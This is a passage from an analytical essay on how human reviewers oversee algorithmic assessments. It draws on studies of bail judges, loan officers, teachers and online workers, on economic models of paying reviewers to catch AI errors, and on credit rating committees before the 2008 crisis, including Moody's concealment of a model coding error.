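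Their use of *private information*, meaning facts that the judge has but the algorithm does not use, set them apart. In this city, such facts included the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial services officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. The judges generally decided from the written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen.

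They tested the role of this information by building a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the factors in the original scores. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so they must have been getting something useful from outside those factors. The other judges did worse than their imitations, which suggests that they would have decided more accurately if they had ignored all other information.

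Both groups had access to the same kind of report, so extra facts alone were not enough. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict it better. In a survey, they placed more importance on race and other demographic factors, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The survey answers fit the court records, although judges' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their decisions.

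Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, charts their decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the following work periods, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges showed no such drop.

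Private information can explain good overrides outside the courts too. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of doctors who depart from treatment guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Guidelines differ from scores, but both leave out facts about the individual, and someone has to judge which of those facts matter.

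### A recommendation as cover

A recommendation can change a decision without adding any information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm also recommended release.

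Something similar may have happened in Virginia. The state designed its risk tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, but sentences fell overall after the courts adopted it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have. The researchers hypothesize that a low score gave judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient.

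If so, the person signing off bears less responsibility because of the model's assessment, even though sign-off is supposed to make them responsible for that assessment.

Public scrutiny does not seem to fix this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did little for public safety.

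Newer work on courts has not overturned these findings. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) tests the PSA again in a randomised trial in Utah. Its researchers have all the information available to the judges, including the written statements that justify an arrest. These data should make it easier to tell which facts outside the score help judges and which mislead them.

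### Faults that a reviewer can see

The most encouraging account of overrides comes from a field experiment in lending, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Loan officers reviewed the recommendations of an algorithm that was already very accurate, and the officers and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gain came from a few cases in which officers corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Officers made the decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often.

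The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Those who saw them did not override much more often, but they chose their overrides better. They were especially likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm's factors seemed to contradict each other or the case. Lu says this reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of loans that went bad. He gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much a lender would gain.

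The woman with the missing credit limit shows why seeing the factors might help. If the officer sees only her score of 672, he has no reason to suspect the substituted figure. If the screen also shows that the model lowered her score for using 90% of her available credit, he can compare this with the $1,800 she owes and the blank where her limit should be. He can then see that one of the inputs must be wrong, even though he still does not understand how the model works, and he may ask her for the limit.

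In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong risk scores, and the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could compare it with the caller's account and the family's records. Like the loan officers, they could notice that a result did not fit the case without finding the fault in the system.

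Wrong inputs are easier to catch than ordinary prediction errors, because the right information is often somewhere in the file. When a model gives a defendant a low score from correct data and he later commits a crime, the file may have contained no warning. A reviewer who is good at spotting wrong inputs may therefore be no good at predicting who will reoffend.

Evidence from hiring also favours overriding less often. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires, though some may have had good reasons for individual exceptions. By contrast, the good and bad bail judges overrode at similar rates.

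### Learning when to disagree

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. So even if seeing a model's reasons helped the loan officers, explanations may not help generally.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think people would do better with AI if they got feedback. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with feedback. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no way to discover when the AI had misled them.

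When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although that estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with a small loss. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes whether to trust the AI. Otherwise, an explanation may persuade people to accept an answer without helping them judge it.

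This reading is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. None of the papers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, and researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks on which people can learn quickly. Berger and colleagues checked whether the differences between studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded could explain the result. Its direction held up, but Berger and colleagues say that only new experiments can show cause and effect. In three studies with records of each trial, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals about when to do so.

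Their argument also makes the meta-analysis less discouraging. People who are new to a model and never learn which of its answers were wrong can hardly be expected to know when to override it. Years of working with the same model might help, though experience teaches little if the results come back late or not at all. The bail judges had years of experience, and 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm.

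Bail judges and loan officers both get patchy feedback. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, and a loan officer may hear whether a customer repaid, if someone passes the information on. Neither learns how the people they detained or refused would have behaved.

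## Why do reviewers leave wrong assessments standing?

A reviewer can fail by changing right assessments, as many of the bail judges did, or by letting wrong ones through. The second failure has two main explanations. One is that the reviewer looks at the case, but the assessment she has already seen, or her belief that a machine produced it, sways her judgement. The other is that she gains little by checking, because it takes effort and the model is usually right. The difference matters because paying more for careful work will do little if reviewers already look carefully and are misled. Experiments can separate the two explanations by varying only the apparent source of an assessment, or only the effort needed to reject it.

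### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered online survey of 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers varied only the mark's apparent source. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given it, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong.

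A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct, and each correct answer was worth two points. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was three points too high. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher a version and a label, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one. Teachers could correct the grader without knowing how it worked, because the page gave them everything they needed to work out the fair mark.

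| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the estimated difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance from the fair mark when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's.

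When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

The label accounts for only a small part of the error. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points off. Teachers who believed that a colleague had marked the work were still off by an average of 1.4 points in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one, so nearly half of the harsh error and almost two-thirds of the lenient error remained after their review.

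Goulas and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of anchoring. It is unclear how much of the gap anchoring explains, because every teacher saw a 5 before marking. Some teachers may not have agreed that each answer was worth two points. Others may have wanted to reward effort, and several said they consider illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life when they grade. The researchers repeated their analysis with fair marks one point higher and one point lower, and the effect of the label hardly changed.

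Reading the list took the same effort whoever had suggested the mark, so effort alone cannot explain why the label mattered. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. A belief that the AI was more accurate therefore does not seem to explain why they checked it less. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

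The researchers argue that teachers let a harsh AI mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. They estimated the two separately, so the shares need not add up to 100%. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings that teachers gave the AI. Teachers also rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. The experiment is good evidence that the label changed some marks, but much weaker evidence of why it did so.

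The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero for teachers outside these groups. The estimates for some groups overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that staff who are comfortable with technology make the best reviewers.

In this survey, each teacher marked one exercise for an imaginary pupil. The survey took about seven minutes, and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each one completed, regardless of how accurate the mark was. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors will also miss subtler ones. That is plausible, but teachers may check more carefully when a real child's grade is at stake. The researchers also accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on the AI or judge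 more independently.

### Which reviewers miss errors

The Greek teachers as a group had doubts about AI grading but still deferred to harsh marks. Differences between individuals may still matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each paired with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The workers had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

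A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had taken a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable group, so an employer who does not select reviewers for scepticism may well get people who tend to accept what they see.

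The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, so their false override rate was higher as well as their detection rate. Rejecting more suggestions helped them overall because more than half were wrong. With a model that is rarely wrong, the extra false overrides could easily outweigh the extra corrections, as they did for the more suspicious reviewer in the earlier example. The experiment therefore does not show that a bank with an accurate model should hire sceptics.

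How often workers caught the AI's mistakes depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt figure, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know that emissions from purchased electricity can be counted in two ways, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

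These workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so they do not seem to have rushed past the errors. Many probably looked at the table but did not know enough to see the problem. People reviewing a model they cannot audit are usually in the same position.

First impressions of the AI had no clear effect. Some workers saw three wrong suggestions at the start and others saw three right ones, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with firm opinions of AI, or may have judged each table separately.

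### When rejecting an assessment makes more work

The same experiment also varied how much work it took to object. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. Everyone saw the same tables, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra work, just as the Greek experiment isolated the effect of the label.

The extra work of supplying the right figure made workers less likely to reject suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Four in seven suggestions were wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

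The effect was small, but the workers had little work to do, since they only had to copy one number from a table. A loan officer who must write a memo and get a manager's approval for each override has a stronger reason to let a doubtful score stand. Beck and colleagues propose having one person flag errors and another correct them.

In Huang and colleagues' theory of how workers check AI output, a worker who finds an error must redo the task, and that effort reduces what she gains by finding it. They also show that two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors may behave very differently, with one checking the AI's work carefully and the other accepting it unchecked. Both are acting rationally, and neither is biased towards machines.

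A small bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in a study by Beck and colleagues. They offered half of their workers £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect about 7.5 pence from the offer, less than a penny per table, so the result is weak evidence about whether larger rewards would persuade reviewers to make the effort to correct errors.

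### What it costs to pay for checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argue that such rewards may have to be very large. They say that motivating people to check a model costs more as the model becomes more reliable, a problem they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. This happens because the employer cannot see how much effort a reviewer makes and so pays for results.

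Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each final output that is correct. If the reviewer signs without checking, the output is correct whenever the model is right, which has probability 1 − *p*. If she checks, she also corrects a share *q* of the model's errors, and the probability rises to 1 − *p* + *pq*. Checking therefore raises her chance of earning the bonus by only *pq*. If she values the time and effort of a check at *c*, checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus is at least *c*/(*pq*).

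If a check costs $1 and catches half of the errors (*q* = 50%), the smallest sufficient bonus depends on the model's error rate as follows.

| Model error rate | Bonus per correct output | Total bonuses for 1,000 cases | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $19,000 | 50 |
| 1% | $200 | $199,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1,999,000 | 0.5 |

In every row, checking 1,000 cases takes $1,000 worth of the reviewer's effort. The employer pays far more than that because the bonus also rewards her for all the answers the model got right without her. If the employer could see whether she had checked, it could pay her $1 a case.

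According to a summary of the research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation in this position may reasonably delay adopting better AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable model that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends models with predictable weaknesses. Under the formula, such weaknesses make it easier to motivate checking. If a model with a 1% error rate made all its mistakes in a known tenth of the cases, its error rate in those cases would be 10%, and a $20 bonus would be enough to get them checked. A reviewer who knows nothing about a model's error record cannot focus her checks this way.

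### Cleverer ways to pay for accuracy

Instead of paying a fixed sum for each correct output, an employer could check a random sample, reward only very high accuracy, or compare a reviewer's answers with those of other reviewers. Yin and colleagues prove that no such scheme fully solves the problem. Their theorem covers any payment, including a partly random one, that depends only on which outputs are correct and never falls when more outputs are correct. They assume that reviewers know the model's error rate and the pay rule, weigh expected pay against effort, and never have to pay money back.

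As in the bonus example, extra effort can improve the final accuracy only when the model is wrong, so its effect shrinks in proportion to *p*. To keep the same effort worthwhile, pay has to rise more steeply with accuracy as the model improves. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and reviewers value every dollar equally, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. This bound gives the hundredfold increase in the table.

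A curved pay rule can be cheaper because it can stay flat at low accuracy and rise steeply only near 100%. For reviewers who value every dollar equally, Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment must still be at least *C* log(1/*p*), with a different constant. This minimum also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly than 1/*p*. When the model error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold while log(1/*p*) only triples. A real scheme may cost more than the minimum, but the general theorem is still much less alarming than the $2,000 bonus.

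The proof also assumes that one pay rule must work however accurate the model becomes. An employer who knows the current error rate can spend less by basing the bonus on a large batch. Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 assessments from the model with a 1% error rate, and the errors are independent. About 100 errors remain if she checks nothing, and about 50 if she checks everything. An $11,000 bonus for leaving fewer than 75 errors would make checking most of the assessments worthwhile for her, whereas a bonus on every correct output would cost nearly $2 million.

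To pay this bonus fairly, however, the employer has to know how many of the 10,000 final outputs are wrong, and finding out may mean redoing much of the work. The batches must also grow as the model improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer would need about 100,000 cases to tell a careful reviewer from an idle one just as reliably.

### Paying for errors that the employer plants

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find, rather than relying on the model's own mistakes. In a small, random share of cases, the employer makes the AI show a wrong answer and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. Because she cannot tell which cases these are, she has a reason to check all of them.

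Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of cases, and a check again costs $1 and catches half of the errors. A reviewer who checks every case then earns the bonus in 2.5% of them, so a $40 bonus covers the cost of checking. The bonus costs the employer an average of $1 per case, however accurate the model becomes. The employer must also pay to prepare the planted errors, and must withdraw the missed ones before they take effect.

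The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted cases. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the model's output or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise, but the employer needs a supply of them. The employer must also know the right answer to each planted case, and a bank does not know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could plant a score that contradicts the credit report, but this would reward officers for finding contradictions, and an ordinary wrong prediction may not contradict the report.

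Their model also leaves out false overrides. On a yes-no question, a reviewer could reverse every assessment without reading it and collect every bonus, so a real scheme would also have to penalise false overrides. Yin and colleagues tested their approach on opinion survey data and found that it needed about 80% less money for an equally precise estimate. The workers were simulated and followed the researchers' own assumptions, so the result does not show how people would respond.

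### Whether duty or liability changes the result

Few loan officers or doctors earn a bonus for each correct decision. They may check an AI's assessment because they care about the people affected, think checking is their job, or fear blame. Whether these motives solve the problem depends on what triggers them.

Concern about the outcome, like a bonus, gives a reviewer little reason to check when the AI is rarely wrong. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker deciding whether to check adds her reward for success to her loss from failure, then multiplies the sum by the AI's error rate. Suppose an undetected error would bother an officer as much as losing $500. If checking again costs $1 and catches half of the errors, it is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong in at least 0.4% of cases. She will check an AI that errs in 1% of cases but not one that errs in 0.1%, and caring more about errors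 would lower the threshold without removing it.

A sense of duty can keep a reviewer checking however rare errors become. If she is uncomfortable signing a file she has not read, she feels that discomfort whether or not the model is wrong, and she will keep checking as long as the discomfort outweighs the effort. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only payments for accuracy.

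People make some effort even when they aren't paid for accuracy. The Greek teachers earned nothing for a fair mark and still removed about half of the harsh error on average, and some of Beck and colleagues' workers sent messages about their own motivation to do the task well. But errors were common in both experiments, so neither tested whether attention lasts when nearly every assessment is right. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention, but gives no data, so the question remains open.

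Liability could weaken the result more directly, because Yin and colleagues assume a reviewer never has to pay anything. Suppose she owed a $200 fine for each wrong output from the 1% model. She would have the same reason to check as with the $200 bonus, but she would pay only when an error got through. A careful reviewer would leave about five errors in 1,000 cases and owe $1,000. To cover her fines and effort, the employer would have to pay her about $2 per case, compared with $199 under the bonus scheme. With the 0.1% model, the fine would have to be $2,000, but she would pay it a tenth as often, so the employer's cost would stay the same.

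Fining reviewers for errors works only if the employer discovers the errors and the reviewers can afford the fines. If the employer discovers one error in ten, each fine has to be ten times as large as it would be if every error were discovered. Wrongful refusals of credit may never be discovered.

Liability must also fall equally on reviewers who accept a wrong assessment and those who override a right one. It often seems to fall unequally. The EDPS describes operators who are afraid to override, and the bail judges Albright studied could use a lenient recommendation to deflect blame. Where agreeing with the model is easier to defend than overriding it, heavier liability gives reviewers another reason to leave wrong assessments standing.

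## What happened when credit rating committees approved model output?

The judges, loan officers and teachers in the earlier studies reviewed assessments alone, often in a few minutes. At the three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, a model estimated the risk of a new security and a committee of analysts then decided its rating. The analysts were specialists, worked for the firm that ran the model, and had the authority to depart from its result. In principle they could also examine the model, unlike a loan officer using a credit score bought from another firm. Their record before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 shows how review can fail even when the reviewers have expertise and access to the model.

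### How a pool of risky debts became mostly AAA

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a vehicle that buys a pool of debts, such as company loans or mortgage securities, and pays for them by selling notes to investors in layers called tranches. Losses on the pool hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn AAA, the highest rating, even if the debts are fairly risky. A rating model sized the AAA portion by simulating many possible futures for the pool and finding a level of loss that almost none of them exceeded. If that level was 30%, up to 70% of the deal could be AAA. The committee could change the model's inputs, such as how likely the debts were to default together, or accept a larger AAA portion than the model implied.

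Fitch defined "almost never" as a probability of at most 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, for a seven-year deal, according to Griffin and Tang (2009) in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* Each tranche also had to pass a cash-flow test, in which the underwriter (the bank that arranged the deal) simulated payments under dozens of combinations of interest rates, recoveries and default timing. In the paper's example, the AAA tranche had to withstand a loss of more than 30% even in the worst combination. The bank and the agency might revise both figures several times before they agreed.

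Investors had no part in these discussions. Many had little reliable information about a deal before it closed and relied on the rating, so they could hardly audit the assessment. The banks, by contrast, got the rating software free from the agencies and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

### What the committees added

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three agencies, which they do not name. On average, 63.4% of a deal could be rated AAA under the agency's model, but 75.5% received that rating. They call this difference, which averaged 12.1 percentage points, the adjustment. It was positive in 84% of deals.

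The agency's model was fairly ordinary. The researchers built a simple simulation, fed it the agency's average inputs for each deal, and got AAA portions that had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. The AAA portions that the agency approved had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's.

Additions to the AAA portion were largest where the model-implied portion was smallest, so very different pools ended up with AAA portions of similar size. In the fifth of deals with the smallest model-implied AAA portions, the model-implied average was 42.6% and the final figure was 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the final figure was 85.3% and the average adjustment was close to zero. The most extreme cases were CDOs that had bought notes from other CDOs. Among those with the lowest model results, the AAA portion rose from 29% to 76%.

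The collateral manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash explained almost none of the variation in the additions, and only 6% of the deals had insurance. The agencies said openly that committees decided ratings and considered these features, along with the legal documents. Few of them went into the model, so a committee may have had good reasons to go beyond it. But deals with more collateral relative to their debts received smaller additions, when they should have received larger ones. The cash-flow tests did not explain the additions either, since among the 408 deals with the necessary data, those with better margins in the tests tended to receive smaller additions.

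Agencies later downgraded deals with larger AAA additions more severely. An extra 10 percentage points of AAA was associated with roughly 20% to 40% higher odds of a worse downgrade, depending on which other factors were controlled for. If the committees had known something useful that the model left out, these deals should have held up at least as well as the others. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

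Griffin and Tang cannot rule out an unmeasured reason for the additions. The downgrades might also mean that the model had correctly identified the weaker deals, since the additions were largely the inverse of the model's results. That would not excuse the committees, because their additions would have hidden a correct warning.

The agency was also lenient about an input, the default standard. Before April 2007, about 91% of AAA tranches met only the standard that the agency had published for AA, two steps lower. New deals then began to meet the published AAA standard, while older ones continued under the looser one. The looser standard increased the share rated AAA by only about 2.7 percentage points. Using their own simulation, the researchers made a rough estimate that, with this leniency and the additions both taken into account, the average AAA tranche deserved a BBB, eight steps below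 AAA.

### Two departments with the same model

The agency's surveillance department ran the same model on a deal after its notes had been sold. Unlike the ratings group, it did not have to win business from the banks. Griffin and Tang compared the two departments' inputs for 355 CDOs in a second study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011). They used only deals whose first surveillance report appeared within 180 days of the rating.

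On average, the surveillance analysts estimated the correlation between defaults to be about 15% higher. They rated the debts in the pool at least one notch (one step on the rating scale) worse in 37% of deals and at least one notch better in 10%. These changes raised the loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5% of the pool to about 34%.

That is small compared with the 12.1-point additions in the earlier study, but banks often built deals to pass the test narrowly. About 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the test when it was run with the surveillance department's figures. The agency does not appear to have acted on this.

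The surveillance figures also predicted downgrades better. The further the ratings group's estimate of correlation was below the surveillance group's, the more severe the later downgrade tended to be. The effect was modest for a typical deal, with an average gap raising the odds of a worse downgrade by about 9%.

The mortgage market's collapse in 2007 doesn't fully explain the gap between the two departments, because the gap was already there before then. Changes to the pools don't fully explain it either. A CDO often keeps buying debts after it receives its rating, so the surveillance analysts may have seen a different pool, but the gap remained in deals whose pools were complete or nearly complete.

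Better resources do not seem to explain the surveillance group's accuracy. Griffin and Tang report a common perception that the ratings analysts had higher pay and more staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, examined all three and found that their surveillance processes appeared less robust than their processes for initial ratings (SEC, 2008). Griffin and Tang emphasise that the ratings analysts, unlike the surveillance group, dealt with the banks.

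### A wrong assumption in every deal

Committee additions made ratings worse, but they cannot explain most of the collapse. By the end of July 2009, only 37% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's first study were intact. Their figures show that the kinds of CDO with the largest additions were not the ones that fared worst.

| What the CDO had bought | Average addition to the AAA portion | AAA tranches that lost the rating |
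|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 10.4 points | 24% |
| Loans | 16.0 points | 30% |
| Other CDOs' notes | 14.7 points | 63% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 79% |

CDOs of mortgage securities received the smallest additions and did worst, although the gap may have narrowed later, because large-scale downgrades of loan deals had begun only in April 2009. The link between additions and downgrades therefore appears in comparisons of deals of the same kind. Differences between kinds of deal seem to have another cause, most likely how closely mortgage defaults were correlated.

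Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the lender recovers nothing from a loan that defaults. The top tranche loses money only if more than 30 loans default. The chance of this is practically zero if the loans default independently, but it is 5%, far too high for an AAA rating, if a fall in house prices would make them all default together. Each loan is equally risky in both cases, so even a careful check of every loan would not reveal the difference between the two pools.

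The agencies later admitted that their correlation assumptions had been too low, but said they had based them on historical data and had not biased them to please clients. A committee reviewing one deal could have asked whether its correlation figure followed the agency's usual method, but it could not have learned from that deal whether the method was right.

Even an audit of past results might have reassured the committees, because AAA tranches of CDOs were as stable as AAA corporate bonds in their early years. When deals share an assumption about a nationwide fall in house prices, hundreds of successes during a boom are weak evidence, because none of them tests that assumption. The error in the FDIC's example, a credit score that underestimated defaults, was easier to detect because some borrowers default every year. To question the correlation figure before 2007, someone would have had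 to study the housing market or test how a much higher figure would change the ratings.

### A coding error that the committee knew about

In another case, the reviewers knew what was wrong. The SEC (2010) investigated how Moody's had rated constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), vehicles that issued notes to investors and sold insurance against defaults by large companies. The notes promised ten years of interest at two percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. CPDOs were new, so Moody's had to build a model for them. In September 2006 it gave the first notes its top rating, and by the end of the year it had rated the notes of eleven more issuers.

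In January 2007, a Moody's analyst in New York was helping with a deal for an American investment bank, whose model gave a different result from Moody's. Asked to explain the difference, the analyst found a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers, whose notes had a combined face value of just under $1 billion.

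Re-performance thus exposed an error that approving one rating after another had not. Outsiders had some reason for suspicion, because a competitor had criticised Moody's ratings of these notes and the promised return was high for a top rating. By comparison, AAA-rated notes in Griffin and Tang's sample of CDOs, a different product from CPDOs, offered on average about a third of a percentage point over their benchmark.

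Moody's corrected the code on 12 February 2007 but did not change the ratings. In a January email, a committee member had preferred accepting lenient inputs to allowing "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". On 27 April, after further analysis, the committee voted against downgrading. The notes were generally performing well, and the members could not see how to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. According to the SEC, they also broke Moody's own rules by considering the harm to the company's reputation, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and their wish not to prove the competitor right.

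The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, but cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* exposed the error that May. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three of the managers involved. The SEC did not bring a fraud case, because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over conduct in Europe.

These committee members had almost everything that Crootof and colleagues require of a reviewer who is responsible for a decision. They knew about the fault, had the expertise to understand it and the power to correct the ratings, and spent three months on the decision. An explanation of the model would not have told them anything they needed to know. The SEC concluded that the members had believed nobody would find out. A colleague from outside the group, with the right to reopen the ratings or report the error, might have made a difference.

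### Departures without written reasons

Records of why a committee departed from its model's result make it much easier to judge whether the committee improved on the model. The SEC's 2008 examination found that the rating agencies had not always kept such records for mortgage securities and CDOs. They also had not always documented the reasons for committee decisions or who took part in the rating. None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products.

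When a committee doesn't record why it adjusted a rating, the adjustment may still be right, but the agency can't learn which kinds of adjustment help. If some committees raise ratings because the manager is experienced and others because the deal has insurance, a record of their reasons would let the agency compare how the two groups of deals turned out. Without that record, researchers have to test possible reasons against the data, as Griffin and Tang did, and may overlook the real one.

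An analyst who noticed a problem did not necessarily stop a rating. Griffin and Tang describe an email from the SEC's examination in which an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that the firm would rate practically anything.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required rating agencies to establish, enforce and document internal controls over how they determine ratings. But in 2018 the SEC found that Moody's had lacked effective controls over models it obtained from an affiliated company and used to rate mortgage securities between 2010 and 2013. Moody's corrected more than 650 ratings, on securities with a face value of over $49 billion, partly because of errors in those models. In 54 cases, it had not documented why the final rating differed materially from the model-implied rating. Moody's neither admitted nor denied the charges.

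### Did the issuers' money decide the result?

It is harder to draw lessons about model review from this record because committees may have approved inflated ratings to win business for their firms, however much of the model they could see. The seller of a security pays for its rating, and a bank that disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. CDO prospectuses often made a AAA rating a condition of the sale.

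Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, describes how shopping can bias the ratings of commercial mortgage securities. A bank hires only the agencies that offer the most favourable ratings, so investors never see the stricter opinions, and each agency has less reason to be strict. For CDOs of asset-backed securities, Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They call this suggestive evidence of shopping. Griffin and Tang studied a larger sample covering all kinds of CDO and found that the number of agencies made no clear difference once they accounted for the year of issue.

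The fact that banks paid for the ratings explains the additions to AAA portions well. The additions nearly always went in the direction the banks wanted, brought the AAA portions of weak deals up to the usual size, and grew from 2005 to 2007. Payment by the banks also fits the finding that the department in contact with them used the more generous inputs. It explains less about the coding error, which was inadvertent. The firm's reasons for leaving the ratings in place had more to do with its reputation than with any particular client, and a firm that charged investors for ratings might have been just as reluctant to admit a fault. The correlation assumption is harder to attribute to payment. Low figures benefited clients, but the agencies could also have derived them honestly from data for years when house prices had rarely fallen together.

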